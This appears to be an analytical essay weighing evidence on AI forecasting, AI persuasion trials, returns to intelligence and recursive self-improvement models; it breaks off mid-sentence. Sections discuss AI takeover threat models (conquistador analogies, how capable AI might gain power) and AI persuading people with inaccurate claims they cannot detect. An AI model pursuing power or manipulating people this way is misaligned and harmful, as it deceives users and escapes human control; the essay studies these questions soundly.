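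Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim that AI has reached parity with human forecasters. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. It argues that an AI that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, and describes a case where superforecasters barely reacted to news about interest rates and turned out to be right. In its work for clients, it has not found an AI as good as its superforecasters, although it says the sample is small. It also cites the Pros' large lead over AI at Metaculus, but that lead had almost vanished in both 2026 seasons.

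The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone, and each season people and bots forecast about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the first two places and a bot from the startup Preseen came third. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Cup for the first time, in the summer season. AIs also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

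The margin was modest for most of the contest. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot led the best human by 661 points to 621, and AI held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but has since changed his mind.

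A Cup has hundreds of entrants and about fifty questions, so the winner is bound to be lucky as well as skilled, and five places in the top ten are better evidence of skill than first place. The human entrants are also not necessarily the world's best, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* points out. Jeffrey Liang, working alone in Texas, built the winning bot and estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. If bots built this cheaply already match strong human forecasters, developers have probably not exhausted the possible improvements.

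Live contests like these deserve more trust than tests on past events. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that when researchers ask a model about questions that are already settled, its searches can turn up information about the answer. In one such test on 177 questions, a model scored 0.0934 and a crowd of human forecasters scored 0.0952, where lower is better. The researchers had applied a statistical correction to the model but not to the crowd, and without it the model scored 0.0999, which is worse than the crowd.

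### How much headroom forecasting has

Despite their parity in accuracy, AI and human forecasters differ greatly in cost. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the startup FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. Speed is part of capability, and AI forecasters are already well ahead on it. An organisation could ask them ten thousand questions a day, more than any panel of people could answer.

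Neither side seems to have reached the limit of accuracy, either. Two perfect forecasters with the same information would give the same probabilities. But on many questions the Pros and the bots disagreed enough for one team to win by a wide margin, so at least one team was misjudging the evidence or missing some of it.

Evidence from human forecasting supports the same conclusion. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Much of what looked like chance to the ordinary forecasters was therefore predictable. AI developers can also learn in ways that human forecasters can't. They can give a bot only the information available on some past date, change its instructions, and rerun it on the same questions as often as they like, provided they keep later information from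 leaking in. Some also give their bots data that few other forecasters see.

Prediction markets offer another clue, since nobody could consistently beat prices that already reflected everything knowable. FutureSearch's AI made 6% on $100,000 between June and September 2026, and one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The second return is among the best in that market's history, but picking it out afterwards makes it weak evidence, because some traders will get very rich by luck.

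Nearly all this evidence comes from forecasts of the next few months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, believes that people still have an edge over periods of years, though AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check. Political forecasting is also poorly tested on its own, because most contests mix politics with other subjects. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives probabilities from experts and three AI companies for a few political events, so their accuracy can be compared as the outcomes become known.

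Human forecasts are also becoming harder to identify because many forecasters use AI for research. Riviere treats his company's AI as another professional forecaster that helps him improve his predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed their human teams only "simple automated tools". Without that restriction, a team might keep up with a superhuman AI forecaster by consulting it, which would show nothing about the limits of human judgement.

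### Debaters and canvassers against AI

AI has a much clearer lead in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first version June 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, run by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Oxford and other universities.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants didn't know which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

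The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The best could win £1,000, and the debaters and tournament winners also earned more per conversation the closer their results came to the AI's. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
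| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI moved opinions by about 13 points, about 50% more than the elite debaters did. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

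Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed someone's mind, and find out what the AI would have said at any point. This seems to have helped them less than studying AlphaZero's solutions helped the grandmasters. The debaters used more facts afterwards, but their one-point improvement was within the range of chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

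In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and talked to either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. They then decided how much of the bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p. However, the canvassers were working in an unfamiliar medium, and the results might be different face to face.

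### Why the AI won

The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to replies of similar length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take about 1.7 points.

The number of factual claims seems to matter most. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. This is a correlation, and it doesn't explain why claims help. A longer list may simply be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular reader.

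Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making things up.

An earlier and larger study pointed to the same cause. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and other colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point, and a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 percentage points. The methods that made models more persuasive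 also tended to make them less accurate.

In Bostrom's terms, these results are evidence of a speed advantage rather than a quality advantage. Message for message, the AI was no better than a coached debater, which partly supports the idea that people are near the limit of how persuasive a short argument can be. People can't match the AI's speed through training, but the experiment's rules exaggerated its advantage somewhat, since the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of good answers would be faster than they were.

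Speed can't keep increasing persuasion for long either, because people can only read so fast. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, the AI's side of an average conversation already takes about eight minutes to read. Much larger effects would probably require better arguments or longer contact, and the trials don't show whether much better arguments exist.

### Persuasion over months

The effects faded substantially. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from the first three experiments for their opinions again, and 2,782 replied. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor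 the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. In the 2025 study, which followed people for only one month, roughly 40% of the effect remained.

A single conversation is a poor model of a long campaign. An AI that talks to the same person every week might renew the effect or build on it, but it might also become tiresome. A campaign also has opponents, who can use AI themselves, and it has to get people's attention, whereas the participants were paid to sit through the argument. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how many people a message reaches usually varies far more than how persuasive it is, so a mediocre argument can have more effect than an excellent one if it reaches many more people.

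### Acting against one's own interest

None of these experiments tests what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Participants lose nothing by changing their opinion about a policy, and they give up at most £1 by donating. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind in their essay, noting that people often give to charity voluntarily. *AI is Not Normal Technology* counts their predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that are already false or soon will be, but the published trials can't establish that for persuasion.

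These results do weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that trained people are already near the limit of persuasion in general, and that the case that matters for safety is persuading people to act against their self-interest. In text conversations about politics, AI was much more persuasive than some of the best debaters in the world. Anyone who still holds the prediction would have to argue that self-interest is a special barrier, where more facts no longer help.

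That may be true. People examine an argument more carefully when they stand to lose by it, and they can ask friends or simply stop replying. But human swindlers regularly talk people out of their savings, often over weeks of friendly messages. They depend on patience and trust more than on a supply of facts. An AI could be patient with a million people at once, but a 14-minute conversation can't show whether it would win more trust than a skilled swindler. Researchers can't ethically settle the question by experiment, because they would have to try to talk people into serious harm.

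## Historical and economic evidence on what more intelligence buys

In the persuasion trials, AI gained most of its lead by writing faster, which could help only while people kept up with the reading. Similar limits may apply far beyond conversation. If thinking becomes much faster or better while everything else stays the same, the low-returns view predicts modest gains, and Yudkowsky and Soares predict enormous ones. History and economics offer evidence on this dispute, although other things have always changed along with intelligence.

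### The human lead over other apes

The human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet chimpanzees have built nothing like our cities and spacecraft. Sotala describes two inferences that Yudkowsky drew from this in 2013. The first is that the brain's design must have improved as well as its size. Brain size responds quickly to selection, so if a bigger brain had been enough, evolution would probably have produced human intelligence sooner. The second is that each equal gain in ability did not need several times more brain than the last, because a fourfold increase would then not have achieved so much.

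AI researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that human success doesn't come mainly from individual intelligence. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob benefits from knowledge that people have accumulated over thousands of years and from trade with millions of people.

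Experiments with young children give her some support. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 two-year-olds, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orang-utans. On problems about space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees both got 68% right. On problems that involved learning from others or understanding their intentions, the children got 74% right and the apes only about a third. The timing of human success is also consistent with her view. Our species is about 300,000 years old but has farmed for only about 12,000, and brains did not suddenly improve when farming began.

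Culture helps only those who can absorb it, and chimpanzees raised in human homes have learned only a little of what human children learn. AI systems already have much of the written record, and Grace's best guess is that they will be better than people at using it and at coordinating with each other. Her argument therefore matters most for a single AI that is only somewhat smarter than a person, which, like Alice, is unlikely to outdo a society. It is much weaker for millions of copies that share what they learn.

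### The conquistadors

Yudkowsky and Soares use the conquistadors on the If Anyone Builds It site to show how much a fairly small lead in science, technology and strategy can matter. Differences in brains play no significant part in the example. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men.

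These numbers leave out most of the people who fought. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs joined Cortés's siege of the Aztec capital. The Aztecs had driven Cortés out of the city in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox then killed much of the city's population before he returned. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, defended the analogy in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). His third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the early 1500s without such help from disease. Finding allies and exploiting a civil war also take skill.

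But famous conquests are a biased sample because they leave out failures such as Pánfilo de Narváez's expedition, which landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, only four of whom are known to have survived. The Spanish advantage also consisted largely of ships, steel, horses and written knowledge that many generations had produced. The conquests are therefore better evidence of how much power a technological lead can bring than of how quickly a superior mind without such a lead could create one.

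### The Manhattan Project

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that intelligence alone achieves little. His example is the project that built the first atomic bombs, which brought together many of the best physicists alive. He cites a calculation by the historian Alex Wellerstein that Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for 4% of the project's cost of almost $2 billion, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. Grace makes a similar point about time. The project still took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the century's most brilliant mathematicians, joined it.

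Los Alamos's 4% share of the spending understates what intelligence was worth to the project, for two reasons. It leaves out the scientists in Chicago, Berkeley and New York who did much of the thinking behind the plants. Better ideas could also have made the plants much cheaper. The project gave up on separating uranium with centrifuges after trouble with the prototypes, and relied on other methods, including gaseous diffusion. Modern centrifuges need about a fiftieth as much electricity as gaseous diffusion.

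A budget records what people spent with the ideas they had, so it can't show how much money better ideas would have saved. But even with modern centrifuge designs, the project would still have had to mine uranium, build factories and train thousands of workers.

### What limits human experts

Sotala draws on research into how people become experts. Practice helps only if the learner finds out what went wrong. He cites a 1992 review by James Shanteau, which found expertise among weather forecasters, test pilots, accountants and chess masters, but little among stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists. A weather forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and soon learns whether it was right, while an intelligence analyst faces a new problem each time and may never find out.

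The subject must also be predictable. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed in 2009 that experts can trust their intuition only where visible clues have a stable relationship to what happens next. They thought individual share prices and long-term political events offered almost no such clues.

A machine would share both limits. Mukunda illustrates the value of feedback with two attempts to build an aeroplane in 1903. Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his design didn't work at full size and the aircraft crashed into the Potomac River. The Wrights had tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel.

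Both limits can also change. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory of the atmosphere, so a more capable mind might find reliable clues where people see none. Feedback can come from existing records as well as new experiments. Chess players improve by guessing a grandmaster's next move in an old game and then looking it up, and an AI could do the same with a vast number of records at once. Sotala thinks an AI could get far this way in mathematics or software security, but would probably need new experiments in physics.

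Other limits on experts come from the brain. According to Klein, people imagining how a situation will develop can usually handle about three causes and six steps, and he suspects that working memory is the reason. People also have to stop thinking about the whole problem while they investigate a part of it. A computer simulation can have tens of thousands of variables, and an AI could investigate many parts of a problem at once. Sotala warns that extra memory chips would not be enough, because people with better working memories may simply be better at ignoring irrelevant information.

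Human brain size is limited by the birth canal and the energy that neurons use, and neurons send signals slowly and unreliably. Sotala sees no reason why the returns to intelligence should start to fall sharply at exactly the level these constraints allow. He adds that returns may have been diminishing all along while remaining high enough for natural selection to keep favoring greater intelligence.

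Greater ability continues to help, at least within the human range. An American study has followed over 5,000 exceptionally able people identified when they were young.

| Group | Share who earned a patent |
|---|---|
| General population | 1% |
| Lowest quarter of the top 1% in ability | 3.8% |
| Highest quarter of the top 1% | 7.5% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 19% |

The highest quarter was also over seven times as likely as the lowest to get tenure at a leading American university (3% against 0.4%). Schooling, family or motivation may explain some of these differences, but the differences are still evidence against the idea that intelligence stops helping once someone is clever enough for a profession.

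### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that can use them. The same reasoning applies to any job. If thinking takes a share $p$ of a project's time, and AI makes the thinking $s$ times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Suppose a project takes ten months, with eight months of thinking and two months of waiting for experiments, so $p$ is 0.8. Thinking ten times faster cuts the total to 2.8 months, which makes the project about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave the two months of waiting, making the project only five times faster.

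The law assumes the experiments stay the same. A better scientist might choose a more informative experiment and need only one month of waiting, which would double the limit to ten. The law also describes a single project. A million AI scientists could run a million projects at once, each with its own two-month wait, if they had enough laboratories. Amdahl's law therefore firmly limits how much faster thinking can speed up a fixed plan, but it limits the gains from better thinking much less.

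### Research is getting harder

Even where research is mostly thinking, each advance may take more of it than the last. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They started from a simple identity:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}.$$

For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. The growth rate stayed roughly constant, but sustaining it eventually took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher was about an eighteenth as productive. Bloom and colleagues also found declining productivity in crop and medical research. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

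These results give the low-returns view some of its best support. If people find the easy ideas first, a large increase in intelligence may produce only a short burst of progress. Mukunda adds that people will use AI first where feedback is fast and clear, so the remaining problems will be those where intelligence is worth less.

The usual reply is that developers can multiply AI researchers far faster than universities can train people. Over the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, chip density doubled about 21 times and the number of researchers needed for each doubling rose 18-fold. Each doubling therefore took about 15% more researchers than the one before, on average. A population of AI researchers that doubled every year would easily outgrow that requirement.

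Research output would not grow in full proportion to the number of copies, because many of them might try the same ideas, and they would share test factories and, in AI research, the computing power for experiments. Bloom's figures also count researchers without measuring their ability. They show what happened when companies hired more researchers of roughly the usual kind, so they provide little evidence about researchers who are better than any human.

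### Intelligence saturation

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu extend the idea of a bottleneck to the whole economy in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They divide the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. Physical work changes the world, and intelligence helps people do it well. AI can expand the intelligence sector as fast as computing grows, but the supply of machines, buildings and manual labor grows much more slowly.

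A standard way to combine the two sectors is

$$Y = \left[\alpha P^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) I^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma},$$

where $Y$ is total output, $P$ is physical input, $I$ is intelligence, and $\alpha$ is the weight on physical input. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the two are complements, and output levels off as intelligence grows without limit:

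$$Y \to \alpha^{1/\rho} P.$$

Kording and Marinescu call this saturation. The height of the limit depends greatly on $\sigma$. The illustration below starts both inputs at 1 and weights them equally.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with unlimited intelligence |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times the starting level |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a job that is half thinking. At 0.9, the gains from more intelligence still level off, but only after the economy has grown enormously. Economists can estimate the elasticity from past changes, but those were small compared with what AI might bring, and the elasticity could change as AI advances. The model shows that the gains could level off, but not that this would happen soon.

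The limit also rises in proportion to physical input, $P$, which will grow if AI designs better factories or robots that can build more robots. After saturation, progress would depend on how fast the physical economy can grow, which might still be much faster than today.

### Amodei's estimate for biology

Amodei thinks powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years, a speed-up of about ten times. He bases this rough estimate on his five limiting factors, which range from the speed of the outside world to physical law.

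Amodei's main argument is that a small number of discoveries drive much of the progress, and that the same people often make several of them. This suggests that skill matters as well as data. Some discoveries also came long after they became possible. Biologists noticed the DNA sequences now called CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, but nobody used the system to edit genes until some 25 years later. AI scientists could look for such overlooked opportunities everywhere at once. He doesn't expect a hundredfold or thousandfold speed-up, because some experiments take a fixed time and researchers have to learn from one before planning the next.

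Under Amdahl's law, AI could speed up a fixed research plan tenfold only if it eliminated at least 90% of the time the plan takes. Growing cells and following patients probably take far more than the remaining tenth. Amodei's estimate therefore relies on AI choosing better experiments, running more of them in parallel and inventing faster methods, perhaps including some simulations. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much time this would save. Mukunda is sceptical of the estimate because living systems can take years to respond to a treatment.

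Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine gives some idea of how long testing and manufacturing can delay a new design, and how far people can shorten that delay. In January 2020 Moderna settled on the vaccine's genetic sequence two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later. Nearly all of that time went on testing and manufacturing, so a faster designer would have saved almost none of it. But vaccines had usually taken about ten years, and money, urgency and the vaccine's high efficacy removed most of the delay.

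### Code and finished software

Software should be an easy case for AI, because programs run in seconds and tests can check them. The Korea Times column repeats Anthropic's claim that Claude writes more than 80% of the code its engineers merge. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

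A rough calculation shows how Amdahl's law could explain this. If coding became 2.8 times faster but releases only 1.3 times faster, coding was originally a little over a third of the work. Instant coding would then make releases only about 1.6 times faster. This assumes that the highest figure for activity measures coding speed, which it may not, since some of the extra code could be poor or unnecessary.

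Faros AI, which sells tools for tracking software teams, reported in 2025 that developers in teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes. But reviewing a change took 91% longer, and the people doing the reviews had become the bottleneck.

In an early 2025 experiment by METR, sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on software they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since. A later METR study suggested a speed-up, but METR distrusted the result because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

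These findings support the low-returns view for now, but they come from a system in which people still plan, review and approve. If AI takes over those steps too, it will be able to speed up a larger share of the work. Downloads are harder to increase, because people have limited time to try new software.

### AI-discovered drugs

Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the results up to 2023 in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). In Phase I, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 drugs (88%) succeeded, compared with a usual rate of 40% to 65%. In Phase II, which tests whether a drug seems to work in patients, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about normal. The samples are small, but they suggest that AI had become good at designing safe molecules without yet being better than people at working out what causes a disease.

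The best-known example since then is rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the drug, a process that took about 18 months. In a trial of 71 patients, reported in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks among those on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres among those on a placebo. These results came more than three years after the first person took the drug, and they still need to be confirmed in a larger, longer trial.

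More intelligence could help medicine a great deal without making trials any shorter. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI could pick only drugs that work, the same number of trials would produce about ten times as many treatments. The Phase II results for drugs developed with AI don't show this improvement yet, but most of those drugs came from much weaker AI than today's.

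### From capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people became powerful by building technology, while their brains have barely changed since the Stone Age, so they compare AI with people who use AI. They also think that a capable system gains power only if people give it access to money, machines or important decisions, and that people can refuse.

But people have reasons to let capable AI act without their approval. In share trading or computer security, a company that lets AI act immediately may beat a rival that waits for a manager to approve each action. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that customers and regulators also punish unsafe products, as some makers of self-driving cars have found. How much access AI gets will therefore depend partly on laws and competition, so measuring its abilities isn't enough to determine how powerful it will be.

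Grace doubts that intelligence beats other advantages, even when nobody restricts it. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats, for example, but don't rule them. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, a useful but hardly overwhelming advantage. Elected politicians are only somewhat smarter than their voters. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also help people gain power. An AI might start with none of these, and if it works for a company, its wages go to the owners.

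Gains in intelligence may also cancel out when both sides of a contest improve. If brilliant AI prosecutors face brilliant AI defence lawyers, verdicts may be much the same as before. The side that improves first still has an advantage until the other catches up, so intelligence can be very valuable to one competitor even if it does little for everyone together.

However, income is a poor measure of what intelligence achieves. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their innovations create. Someone whose discovery saves thousands of lives may earn an ordinary salary, so the modest returns Grace cites for individuals are compatible with very large returns for society. An AI could likewise be very capable but have little power of its own.

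Grace's examples also compare people who think at similar speeds and cannot copy themselves. She accepts that the amount of AI thinking matters. She expects that AI systems only slightly more capable in total than von Neumann could not take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

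## Models of AI systems improving AI systems

The amount of AI thinking in the world will depend partly on whether AI systems can do AI research. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of that research. Good's intelligence explosion is the extreme case. Researchers have modelled recursive self-improvement with growth equations since the 1980s. These equations show when progress would speed up or fade, but the standard one includes no upper limit, so how far the process could go depends on factors it leaves out.

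### The growth equation

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

- $A$ is the level of technology. For AI it usually means efficiency, the amount of work that a system gets out of each unit of computing power.
- $L$ is the number of researchers, and $\delta$ is a constant for how productive they are.
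- $\lambda$ measures duplicated effort. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast.
- $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0, a team of fixed size improves $A$ by the same percentage every year. If it is 1, the team adds the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, $C$. When $A$ doubles, the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers, so $L = CA$. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, and three co-authors took this step in a 2026 paper, as Solomonoff had in a similar model in 1985. Substituting for $L$ gives

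$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = kA^{r}, \qquad r = 1 + \lambda - \beta,$$

where $k = \delta C^{\lambda}$. At $r = 1$, growth is exponential. It speeds up if $r$ is above 1, which happens when $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, so that the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of the work.

The time that $A$ takes to rise from 1 to some level $a$ is

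$$t = \int_1^a \frac{dA}{kA^r} = \frac{a^{1-r} - 1}{k(1-r)},$$

or $(\ln a)/k$ when $r$ is exactly 1. With $k$ set at 1 per year, small differences in $r$ matter a great deal.

| $r$ | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.9 years | 74 years |
| 1.0 | 6.9 years | 13.8 years |
| 1.2 | 3.7 years | 4.7 years |

At $r = 1.2$, $A$ becomes infinite after five years. Nobody expects that to happen, so the equation must stop describing reality before then. At $r = 0.8$, the percentage growth rate keeps falling, but $A$ never stops growing.

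Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, chip performance grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on chips by about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by about 3. A thousandfold gain in efficiency on fixed hardware would therefore equal only about three years of recent progress.

### Efficiency is not intelligence

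In this model, $A$ determines how much work a computer can do but doesn't directly affect how good the work is. A millionfold gain in $A$ would produce a million times as many AI researchers of the same ability. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion.

Having more researchers may not make up for lower ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the usual model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore treats efficiency and capability separately and defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform.

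Ord regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems doing research could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But the model assumes that AI can already do research as well as people. If AI lacks a necessary skill, making it more efficient won't give it that skill.

Some measures of capability could become infinite without much else changing. For example, METR's time horizon would be infinite for a system that never failed at the kinds of computer work METR tests. Ord points out that such a system might still learn more slowly than a person or lack creativity.

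Self-improvement could also make AI much better at AI research than at anything else. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the "narrow" abilities that improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that matter to the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. AI might become superhuman at shortening training runs, where researchers can measure whether an idea worked, but improve much less at running a hospital.

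### Rounds of improvement

Ord's paper, published in August 2026, corrects two assumptions that are easy to draw from the standard equation. First, growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity by any date. If $dA/dt = A \ln A$, growth is faster than any exponential, but $A$ is always finite. Starting from 10, $A$ would pass 500 after one year and 24 million after two. This could happen if $A$ were the number of AI researchers and each contributed slightly more as their number grew, because they learned from one another.

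The other assumption is that improvement is continuous. In practice, AI systems improve in rounds, since a better system has to exist before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Suppose each round takes a year and adds $A^2$ to $A$. Starting from 10, $A$ grows to 110 after one round, 12,210 after two, and about 149 million after three. This is extraordinarily fast, but $A$ remains finite after any number of rounds. Under the continuous version of the same rule, $dA/dt = A^2$, $A$ reaches infinity in about five weeks.

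For $A$ to become infinite by some date, the rounds must shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Solomonoff's model from 1985 works this way. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, they then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. The total is

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}.$$

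Real rounds of improvement probably can't shrink like this. Developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. Rewriting the program that runs a model can take seconds, but Ord expects the gains from that alone to run out quickly.

He therefore expects a sequence of phases. Progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers sustain. It accelerates as AI takes over their work and shortens each round, then settles into a much faster exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter. Finally it levels off. A simple equation for the last two phases is

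$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right),$$

where $K$ is the height of the plateau. While $A$ is far below $K$, the growth looks exponential and gives no hint of where it will end.

The plateau might come from any of the ceilings on Ord's list, so it could lie well below the limits of intelligence. It could also arise because the system becomes too large or complicated to improve further. Cunningham and colleagues describe how uneven progress could stop a "growth spurt" early. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one, making that one free would only halve the total cost. Similarly, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

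*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows how a burst could end even if AI remains useful to researchers. Its model uses the ratio of how much each improvement raises later research productivity to how much harder it makes the next improvement. If this ratio is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. But near the limit of a given research approach, further improvements become so difficult that the ratio must fall below 1. A new approach could then start another burst. The length of the development cycle also limits how fast gains can grow. With a ratio of 2, the effect of an improvement can double at most about once per cycle, however many researchers there are.

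Several companies together can sustain growth that none could sustain alone. Under Burtsev's equations, if two companies each have a ratio of 0.7 and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements, the pair has a ratio of 1.1.

### Estimates of $r$

The most prominent recent assessment is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026). Its more than twenty authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, as well as Davidson, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The paper defines $r$ as $\lambda/\beta$ instead of $1 + \lambda - \beta$, but the two versions exceed 1 in the same cases.

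They rely on estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 from the history of three areas of AI research. The central estimates of $\lambda/\beta$ run from 1.2 to 1.9. On average $\lambda$ is 1.40 and $\beta$ is 1.01, so the exponent in the growth equation is 1.39. Each doubling of $A$ then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent rate, nine doublings take

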